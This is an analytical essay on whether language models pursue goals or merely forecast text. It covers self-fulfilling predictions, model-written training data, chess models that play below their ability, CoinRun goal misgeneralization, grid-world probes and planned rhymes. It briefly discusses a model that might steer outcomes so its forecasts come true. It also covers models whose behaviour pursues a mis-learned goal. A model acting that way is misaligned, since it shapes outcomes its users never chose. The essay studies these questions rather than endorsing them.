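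Training on a fixed record doesn't guarantee a harmless predictor either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, note that historical data contain no cases in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, so training gives the model no incentive to take its own influence into account. But training doesn't penalise it for doing so, and the corpus includes people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, from which a model might generalise. For example, a model that knew investors would follow its stock forecasts might predict a fall because the prediction would cause one. Hubinger and colleagues fear that such a model would favour highly predictable futures, which may not be good ones.

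So the calculation shows that pretraining doesn't select for self-fulfilment. It doesn't rule out a base model that aims at it, but we would need separate evidence that one did. G. and Lindsey found some evidence against this when they let the base Llama model continue web text and measured its uncertainty as it wrote. The uncertainty stayed roughly flat under ordinary sampling, fell at low temperatures and rose at high ones. A model that was making its own text easier to predict should have become more certain under ordinary sampling too. But they ran only 20 continuations per temperature, and a model could steer its text in subtler ways.

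The base model's uncertainty was also nearly the same on its own text as on other models' text, so by this measure it didn't recognise its own. The assistant version was clearly more certain on its own text. In another family of models, this difference first appeared when developers trained the model on fixed example responses, before any reward training. A model can therefore learn to recognise its own text without training on its own outputs. This recognition alone doesn't show that the model steers what it writes.

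Even if a base model steered towards predictable text, that wouldn't give it the goal "say Rome". It would favour "Rome" only where that word made the text easier to predict, and would switch to "Paris" wherever "Paris" made it more predictable.

### When models write the training text

Pretraining corpora increasingly contain text by or about earlier models. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched two corpora for typical chatbot phrases. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the older corpus, and is still rare in Dolma. Phrases that report a chatbot's words, such as "the chatbot said", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. These counts don't measure how much of either corpus was written by models, since most generated text doesn't mention chatbots.

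The corpus is fixed during a training run, whoever wrote it, but a model's predictions can influence what later models learn. Suppose that people continue the holiday letter with "Rome" 70% of the time, and a model trained on their letters gives "Rome" a probability of 0.70. A program that always chooses the model's most probable word then writes "Rome" in every letter. If these letters make up half of the next corpus and people's letters make up the other half, "Rome" follows 85% of the time, and the next model gives it a probability of 0.85.

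The next model's feature for "Rome" is then as strong as it is partly because the earlier model's feature caused "Rome" to be written. This is the closest pretraining comes to keeping a prediction because the prediction causes the event it predicts. Yet the new model still does best by matching its corpus. An estimate of 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the matching estimate of 0.85. The share rose because the program always chose the likeliest word. A program that sampled from the unchanged probabilities would have left it at 70%. Millikan's idea of a function passed from ancestors to descendants also fits only loosely, because the new model learns from the earlier model's text and doesn't inherit its features.

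*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports experiments in which language models train on their own text, and surface markers become more common while deep syntax disappears. A model's output can therefore change what its successors predict, even if no model aims at that change.

Training a model to predict an event can also change the event. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve such narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour. The record was fixed, so training still rewarded the model only for matching what it had done before. To reward the model for making its predictions come true, the researchers would have had to score each prediction against what the model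 did afterwards.

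## What behaviour in one setting and in changed settings can show

A model's outputs in one setting can't show whether it has a goal, because some goal always fits them exactly as well as a forecast does. For example, a model that mentions Rome in most holiday letters may be trying to get Rome mentioned, or it may be forecasting what such letters usually say.

### A goal for every distribution

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Its researchers often describe an imperfect agent with the same softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. The agent assigns a value to each action and chooses at random, favouring actions with higher values:

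P(action) = exp(value of that action / β) / sum of exp(value / β) over all actions

The number β works like the temperature setting of a sampling program: the larger it is, the more erratic the agent.

The agent's choices will follow any probability distribution p exactly, wherever p came from, if the value of each action is β log p(action). Dividing these values by β and taking the exponential gives back p(action), and these probabilities already add up to one. In the holiday letter, "Rome", "Paris" and "London" had probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 while the feature was active. An agent with β = 1 that values the three words at −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35 will choose them with these probabilities. So will an agent with β = 10 that values them at −3.5, −13.5 and −33.5, because its values differ by ten times as much but its choices are a tenth as sensitive to those differences.

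The same calculation would assign a goal to a loaded die. Conversely, we can describe any agent's choices as samples from an accurate forecast of those choices. Someone who has only the outputs can therefore describe the system either as pursuing a goal or as sampling from a forecast.

If the agent also cares about what happens later, even more goals fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how far an observer can work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They assume that the observer knows the probability of every action a in every situation s. They prove that for any function v, which gives the long-run value of each situation, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour:

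reward(s, a) = β log p(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here γ measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The observer can choose any v, because every choice is consistent with the behaviour. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is β log p, and the agent appears to care only about its next action. Other choices of v describe agents that accept poor rewards now to get better ones later, and all of these agents behave identically.

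One could object that β log p is hardly a goal, since nobody can write it down without already knowing the whole distribution. "Win the game" is a much shorter description, and it lets us predict moves in positions nobody has seen before. If it accounts for thousands of a system's choices, that seems to be evidence of a goal. But a system trained to predict games between people who were trying to win would make moves that fit the same description, so the goal might be the players' rather than the system's.

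### Looking ahead without a goal

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) refutes another reply, that a forecaster of the next word considers only that word, while an agent with a goal considers where it will lead. The paper compares ordinary language models, which build up a text's probability token by token, with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score.

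Blondel and colleagues prove that each kind of model has an exact counterpart of the other kind. In the counterpart of an energy-based model,

logit of a token = immediate reward for the token + V(the text with that token added)

V(text) = log of the sum of exp(logit) over all possible next tokens

V is the "soft value" of the text so far, which combines the scores of all its possible continuations. A token that ends the text has no V term. Suppose a holiday letter can continue in only three ways.

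| Rest of the letter | Score | Letters per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, then the Colosseum | 1 | 274 |
| Rome, then the Vatican | 1 | 274 |
| Paris, then the Louvre | 1.5 | 452 |

The letter about Paris has the highest score, but "Rome" is the more probable next word. The logit for "Rome" is log(e¹ + e¹) ≈ 1.69, compared with 1.5 for "Paris", which gives "Rome" a probability of about 0.55. An agent that rated whole letters would have to consider the endings to get this probability. A forecaster could get it by counting how many letters continue with "Rome", about 548 in every thousand, because that count already includes every ending that follows the word.

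So a logit can reflect what comes later in a text without anyone having a preference about it. The result also undermines the opposing argument that a next-token predictor can't plan because it is trained on one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can leave a model unable to plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible solution to the training task looks ahead, so any failure must come from the difficulty of reaching it.

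Their proof covers an idealised model that can give any token any logit in any context. A real network has to estimate V from the preceding text alone, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. They tested the theory on synthetic models small enough to sum over every possible text. The proof also doesn't show how a particular model computes a logit, so it doesn't establish whether the model prepares an ending in advance.

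### A weak player and a winning move

If one setting can't separate the two readings, we can change the goal and see whether the behaviour follows it. Suppose a base model is continuing a story in which a taxi driver is taking a passenger to the station, and it writes that the driver turned left. We change the destination to the airport, and it writes that she turned right. The output has followed the goal, but a good forecaster's output would too, because a forecaster has to keep track of what the driver wants, as it did with the thriller's villain.

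The two readings imply different outputs when the person whose behaviour the model is predicting would fail. Chess provides clear examples because Elo ratings measure players' strength and computers can identify the best move. Suppose that a base model is continuing the record of a game, and the player to move can force checkmate by giving up her queen. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 93% of players rated 2400 find this move, but only 6% of players rated 1000 do, and most of the rest take a pawn instead. A system that pursues wins and can see the checkmate would almost always play it, whatever the player's rating.

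| Record that the model is continuing | Chance of the winning move if the model predicts | Chance if it pursues wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weak player | 0.06 | 0.96 |

If the model plays the winning move, the odds of pursuit against prediction rise by a factor of only about 1.03 with the strong player's record, but by a factor of 16 with the weak player's. If the model takes the pawn with the weak player's record, the odds shift towards prediction by a factor of more than 20.

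Before trusting these numbers, the experimenter has to check that the model can find the winning move, since otherwise taking the pawn shows only that it is bad at chess. They also have to check that the model took the player's low rating into account, because a forecaster that overlooked it would give the winning move too high a probability. Even then, the result is evidence only about whether the model has the goal of winning, because a system whose goal was to imitate this player would behave just like the predictor.

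Researchers have trained chess models that allow both checks. In an early example, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. The models received no player ratings. Karvonen then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. A probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill because this helped it predict their moves.

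Karvonen also found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to skill, and added or subtracted it while the model played against the chess engine Stockfish at a low setting. These are the larger model's win rates:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests one possible explanation for the second row: random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. The positions were also strange, which may explain why the win rate never got back to 69.6%. But strangeness can't fully explain the low win rate, since adding the skill direction more than doubled it in the same kind of position. The model could therefore play better than it did, and a system that pursued wins would have had no reason to play below its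 ability.

Later chess models take the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can change the rating while leaving the board alone. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one that receives the ratings as special tokens. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied another, Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at 11 levels of skill. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest level and chooses the best move at higher ones. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200, and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999. (Since the researchers picked the positions for this contrast, the figures don't describe Maia-2's play in general.)

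Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 still represents the position accurately when it imitates a weak player. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and the probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every skill level. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model's internal activity contained the information needed to find the best move even when the model predicted a blunder. But the retrained layer may have learned a connection that the original one lacked, so the result doesn't show that Maia-2 identified the best move and then suppressed it.

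Maia-2's developers built it to copy people's mistakes, so nobody would suspect it of wanting to win. It shows that a low probability for the winning move needn't come from ignorance. To show that a language model pursued wins, an experimenter would need the opposite result, in which the model detected that a player was weak and still played far better than such players do.

### Changing what an action brings about

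An experimenter can also change the consequences of what the model does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

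| Situation | Chance of cheese going left | Chance of cheese going right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mouse goes where it means to only 25% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that goes right in order to get the cheese will switch to the left in both changed situations once it has had enough trials to discover the change, but a mouse that goes right out of habit will not. The last row is more revealing for many purposes, because the cheese hasn't moved and the mouse has to head away from it.

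The result of the test depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt to a new environment, but the training process would have produced a different policy there.

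For a base model, this supports the interpretation that it is forecasting, because pretraining on a fixed corpus would have produced the same model whatever effects its words might later have. But a language model with frozen weights can still adapt in another way, because its input can include information that the consequences of its actions have changed.

Suppose the publisher's writing program has a fault that makes it print "Paris" whenever the model chooses "Rome", and "Rome" whenever it chooses "Paris". A note in the model's input explains this. If the model is trying to get "Rome" onto the page, it should now choose "Paris". But a forecaster might also choose "Paris" if the letter seems to come from someone who knows about the fault and wants to mention Rome. The experimenter could distinguish the two by making clear that the writer doesn't know about the fault. A forecaster would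 then choose "Rome", as the writer would, while a model trying to get "Rome" printed would still choose "Paris". As with the weak chess player, the experiment works by giving the model information that the person it is predicting can't use.

The formal version of Kenton and colleagues' definition divides a causal model into ordinary variables and "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the same system with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure for finding agents then finds one in one description but not in the other. This is a serious problem for discovering agents automatically, but it matters less when an experimenter has already decided which consequence to change and which system to watch.

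### Which goal, if there is one

Changed settings can also narrow down which goal an agent has. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who sees an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can work out that reward, up to a constant. Two environments aren't always enough, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a condition under which at least two reward functions still fit the observed behaviour. Both results assume that the agent is pursuing a reward, so neither helps decide whether a system is an agent.

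The best-known experiments of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agents were rewarded only for getting the coin, and they became good at it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In later tests described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it probably got most of its coins by happening to run into them.

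"Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough.

Even the agents' behaviour in the changed setting may not show that they had a goal. In further experiments, "move right" described their behaviour better than "move to the wall at the end". An agent that always moves right needn't represent any place it is trying to reach. Its behaviour might come from what Ward calls a trigger, a state that reliably causes one kind of behaviour without representing an outcome.

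In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

### A language model in a grid world

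Keys also distracted a language model in the most detailed study of this kind, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it a text map of a square grid with walls, with its position marked A and a destination marked G. The model reasoned in writing and then moved up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to G.

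The 300 grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from no internal walls to a full maze. The model made the correct move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100% in grids without internal walls to 66.6% in full mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then changed each grid in four ways that left it equally difficult. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start and the destination, or exchanged its rows and columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This result and the high accuracy make it unlikely that the model relied on a habit like the CoinRun agents' running to the right. Because the researchers tested for a consistent difference across all 300 grids, they could still have missed a preference that helped on some grids and hurt on others.

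The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the destination. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were incorrect, and 75% of those were towards the key. In an open area, about half of all possible moves bring the model closer to any given square, so many of its mistakes would be towards the key even if it made them at random.

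In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the destination, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the destination 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in an otherwise identical grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when the key was missing, so we can't be sure that the key attracted it.

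They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the task in the prompt. That explanation fits a model that forecasts text, since players in most stories and game transcripts pick up keys. It also fits a model that has acquired a second goal of collecting keys, or one in which the letter K merely triggers a move towards that letter.

#### What the probes found

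Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The better kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually labelled the destination correctly, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as the destination. Its top prediction for the destination was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. So the model's activity contains an approximate map of the grid. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

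The researchers used these maps to test whether inaccuracies in them could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because a wrong move on one map can easily be a right move on another. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls, where several moves are often correct, and 37.4% in full mazes, where usually only one move is. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps.

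Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activity from after reasoning, and 41.5% using activity from before reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activity contains some information about later moves, but not much.

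A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also need to test whether changing the model's activity changes its moves. Arghal and colleagues made two versions of a small grid, differing in the model's position or the destination, and copied activity from the model's run on one version into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, if the copied activity was at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is nearly the same as giving it a different grid. The experiments didn't isolate a state that represents the destination as something to reach.

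#### Where the goal came from

The prompt gave the model the objective of getting from A to G in as few steps as possible. A model that only predicted how a competent reader would respond to that prompt would also head for G, wherever the researchers put it. None of the four changes to the grid can show whether the model was making such a prediction or pursuing G. They change which move is best, but "up" still moves the model up, and Kenton and colleagues' test requires changing what each action does. GPT-OSS-20B was also trained further after pretraining, although even a model trained with rewards can be described as predicting what would come next under certain conditions.

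A grid experiment could adapt the chess case by giving the model the record of a player who keeps walking into dead ends and having it continue that player's moves. If the model represented the player's low skill but still moved straight to G, that would be some evidence that it has a goal.

### If stable behaviour is what a goal consists in

Some philosophers would say that such an experiment is too demanding a test. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys theories on which having a desire is largely a matter of how one would behave. For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has certain desires if its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent with those desires. Neither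 view requires any particular structure inside the system. If GPT-OSS-20B reaches the destination in hundreds of different grids, and its wrong moves are ones that would make sense if its inaccurate map were correct, then on these views that may be all it takes for the model to want to get there.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character combined a language model with a program that stored its memories and plans as text. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

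The party was in the character's description from the start, just as the destination was in GPT-OSS-20B's prompt. Dispositionalists needn't see this as a problem. They can say that a goal that comes from a prompt is still a goal, because people also get many of their goals from instructions. For example, a clerk who sorts letters at her manager's request is still trying to sort them.

This position is reasonable, but it doesn't make every output distribution a sign of a goal. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett counts a system as having beliefs and desires only if treating it that way explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. A goal of β log p doesn't explain the behaviour, because it only restates the probabilities.

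Dispositions also cover what a system would do in situations that never arise, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A chess model that wins whenever it continues a strong player's record, but would blunder if given a weak player's, isn't disposed to bring about wins in general. So a dispositionalist has reason to test the model on the weak player's record too. If a system passed every such test, a dispositionalist would say that it has the goal, but someone who thinks that desires are internal representations would still want to find the representation responsible.

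Most philosophers of mind probably take the second view, at least about belief, according to an estimate that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. But even the first view gives little support to reading "promotes Rome" as an instruction. If goals depend only on how a whole system is disposed to behave, a model could have the goal of mentioning Rome without having a feature that means "say Rome". It could also have a feature that strongly promotes "Rome" but no such goal, because the rest of the model might cancel the feature's effect or use it only where a letter's writer was likely to mention the city.

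## When later computation treats a representation as a target

Many states inside a person or a machine affect its behavior without representing anything. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but it would be odd to say that the neuron represents an order to contract. Ward compares the neuron to the heart, which makes the blood carry oxygen round the body without telling it to. She calls such states triggers and asks what a state would have to do to be more than a trigger. The same question arises when looking for a goal inside a language model, because a feature that promotes "Rome" might only be a trigger for that word.

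### Ward's test

Activity in part of a monkey's premotor cortex makes the monkey grasp things. The monkey uses different fingers for different objects, starts from wherever its hand is, and adjusts its grip if the object is slippery. A list of these movements wouldn't explain why they all end with the monkey holding the object. Ward thinks we can explain this by saying that the activity represents grasping.

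Under her general condition, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to some outcome and could make that contribution through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state produce corresponding changes in the outcome. The cerebellum keeps us balanced while we throw a ball, but its balancing activity doesn't represent throwing, because it would do the same for many other actions. A brain state that has always produced the same grasp still meets the second requirement if it would have produced a different one after the loss of a finger.

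One objection is that we can divide behaviours as finely as we like. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, a heart that can deliver oxygen either way passes the test. Ward sketches two replies. We could let the division depend on what we are trying to explain, but then a state might be a representation for one scientist and not for another. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state responds to them differently, although this may just move the problem to dividing up that system's responses. She doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and points out that theories of perception have the same difficulty with dividing up stimuli.

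Ward also has to answer the signalling tradition, which ties directive content to tight coupling. By Huttegger's test, for instance, last-layer features are the closest to commands because so little computation follows them. Ward replies that signalling theorists assume a signal represents something and then ask whether it is a report or a command, whereas she is asking whether it represents anything at all. If tight coupling were enough for representation, the heart's pumping would count as a command to the blood. She adds that some of these theorists may mean a tight link to a distant outcome rather than to a particular movement, in which case they nearly agree with her.

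She accepts that her view would disqualify many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe. It also seems to exclude some things that programmers call instructions, such as ADD on a simple processor, which has only one circuit for carrying it out. I see no great harm in saying that ADD directs the processor and that a last-layer feature directs the sampler in the same sense. But this doesn't bring the feature any closer to having a goal, because the processor won't search for another way to reach the sum if the circuit fails.

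### Price, Abel and Ho

Ward compares her view with one from a 2001 book by the philosopher Carolyn Price. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes. Since the movement has no single function, we have to mention the person's goal to explain why it was appropriate. The heart's pumping always has the same function, so we can explain it without mentioning a goal.

Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum also moves for different purposes, such as finding food and escaping danger, and could do so however simple the bacterium is inside. Price can be read as also requiring that a different internal state causes the movement on each occasion. But Ward thinks this version excludes too much. An animal might have an internal state that always guides it back to its birthplace to mate, by swimming when it is in water and by flying when it is in the air. That state seems to represent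 a destination even though its function never varies.

Ward's version is easier to apply to features. The word "rabbit" can complete a rhyme, name a pet or insult a tennis player, so its function varies greatly between texts. This variation is a property of the word, and it would be the same for a model whose "rabbit" feature only raised one logit.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as controlling rational behaviour and combining with other representations, but does not offer these two properties as a definition. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Psychologists use this kind of flexibility to tell goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the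 rat stops running to the old place after little further training, they take this as evidence that it had a goal.

Behaviours don't combine the way goals do. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can reach a big piece of cheese by one route that collects a small blue piece, or by another that collects a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the two goals would find a route that collects all three pieces.

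Suppose a researcher strengthens one feature for "Rome" and another for "Paris". If each feature only adds to its own token's logit, the two names compete to be the next word. If later computation treats each feature as a target, we would expect the model to write a sentence that includes both, perhaps about flying to Rome and coming home through Paris.

### Which features could be targets

A language model's behaviours are the words it writes, and an outcome might be a line of verse ending in "rabbit". A target is an outcome that later computation works towards by whatever means the situation requires.

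A last-layer feature that adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" contributes specifically to the model writing "Rome", but it can do this in only one way, so on Ward's account it is a trigger. By contrast, the features that detect that a line of verse is nearly over help the model complete any rhyme, much as the cerebellum helps with any throw, so they don't represent a particular rhyme.

A feature is a better candidate if it changes the words leading up to the outcome, and changes them differently in different texts. A constant addition to one logit can make the promoted word appear in a variety of sentences, as it could with the "hair" feature, so that variety isn't enough. Researchers need to check that the feature changes the words leading up to the outcome through later computation, not by promoting each of those words directly.

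### Planned rhymes in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains the best-known evidence of this kind. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme.

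When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the construction as well as the last word. The "rabbit" features had been activating other features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When they injected a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The rest of the line depended on the poem. After a line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". After one about boxes of books, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". Some other lines were clumsier, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

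The explanation for the "hair" feature relied on amplifying the feature again at every new token, so it doesn't work here. In a test on the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues' intervention had an effect only when applied at the line break, several words before the end of the next line. A fixed addition to the logits at that point would have affected only the next line's first word. The information about "green" had to reach the later words by another route and influence them differently in different poems.

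The planned word seems to meet both parts of Ward's condition. Changing it changes how the line ends, and the model writes different words leading up to the new ending. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a chat model that was trained further after pretraining, so these results can't show what a base model would do.

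### How general the planning is

Later studies have looked for the same thing in open models, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) separates two requirements for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Decoding a future word from the model's activity isn't enough to show either. For example, the outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are easy to predict, but the model doesn't need to plan them.

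Their simplest task needs only one word of preparation. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times stronger greatly raised the probability of "an".

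The "accountant" feature might simply promote "an" directly, which would make it a trigger for both words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened it while holding the other features fixed, so it could affect the output only directly. Strengthening it this way had a much weaker effect, and reduced the probability of the right article about as often as it increased it. Most of the feature's influence therefore passed through other features, including some for choosing between "a" and "an".

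The study found much less backward planning in couplets. The larger models used features for a rhyming sound, and steering these at the end of the first line could change the rhyme at the end of the second. About 40% of steered couplets took the new rhyme, while about 60% of unsteered couplets rhymed correctly. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. A steered model produced it about as often after its original line as after the line it wrote while steered.

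Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. One model had followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

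Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words set up the rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply a new last word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the models had written the line under steering, they chose a word with the steered rhyme at similar rates. In a separate question-answering task, steering towards a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

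The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place when they compared the two versions of the second line, and that context may have fixed the rhyme almost regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes it easier to detect a weaker effect of those words. But their steering may also change the subject of the line. For example, steering towards rhymes with "pain", such as "rain", might make the model write about weather, and a line about weather would often end in "rain" without any preparation for a rhyme.

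Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why finding information in a model's activity isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. They trained probes on three families of models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and found that the activity at the line break predicted the coming rhyme, especially in the larger models. They then replaced this activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B use the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the result comes from only five pairs of poems. The replacement had almost no effect on any other model they tested. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so they could rhyme without a plan at the line break.

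Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, also found that interventions at the line break did nothing in two smaller models. In one of them, injecting a feature for "around" raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457, but only at the last position before the model had to produce the rhyme, when the rest of the line was already written. The feature therefore looks like a trigger for the word, even though the word is a rhyme.

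### Preparation and by-products

A model's activity may contain information about later words simply because the same information helps to predict the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this "breadcrumbs" and contrast it with "pre-caching", in which a model computes something that is useful only later.

Ordinary pretraining can reward pre-caching. Computation at later positions can use the model's activity at earlier ones, so when training reduces an error at the twentieth token, it also adjusts the computation at the fifth. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, so that training shaped the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there.

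They first tried it on an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to apply a function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. The efficient method is to compute the function for each number as it arrives, in case it is needed later. With ordinary training, the model learned this method and reached an error of 0.003 in one version of the task. With myopic training, the error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

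English text gave a very different result. A small model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which suggests that most of the useful information was already there as a by-product of predicting the next token. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

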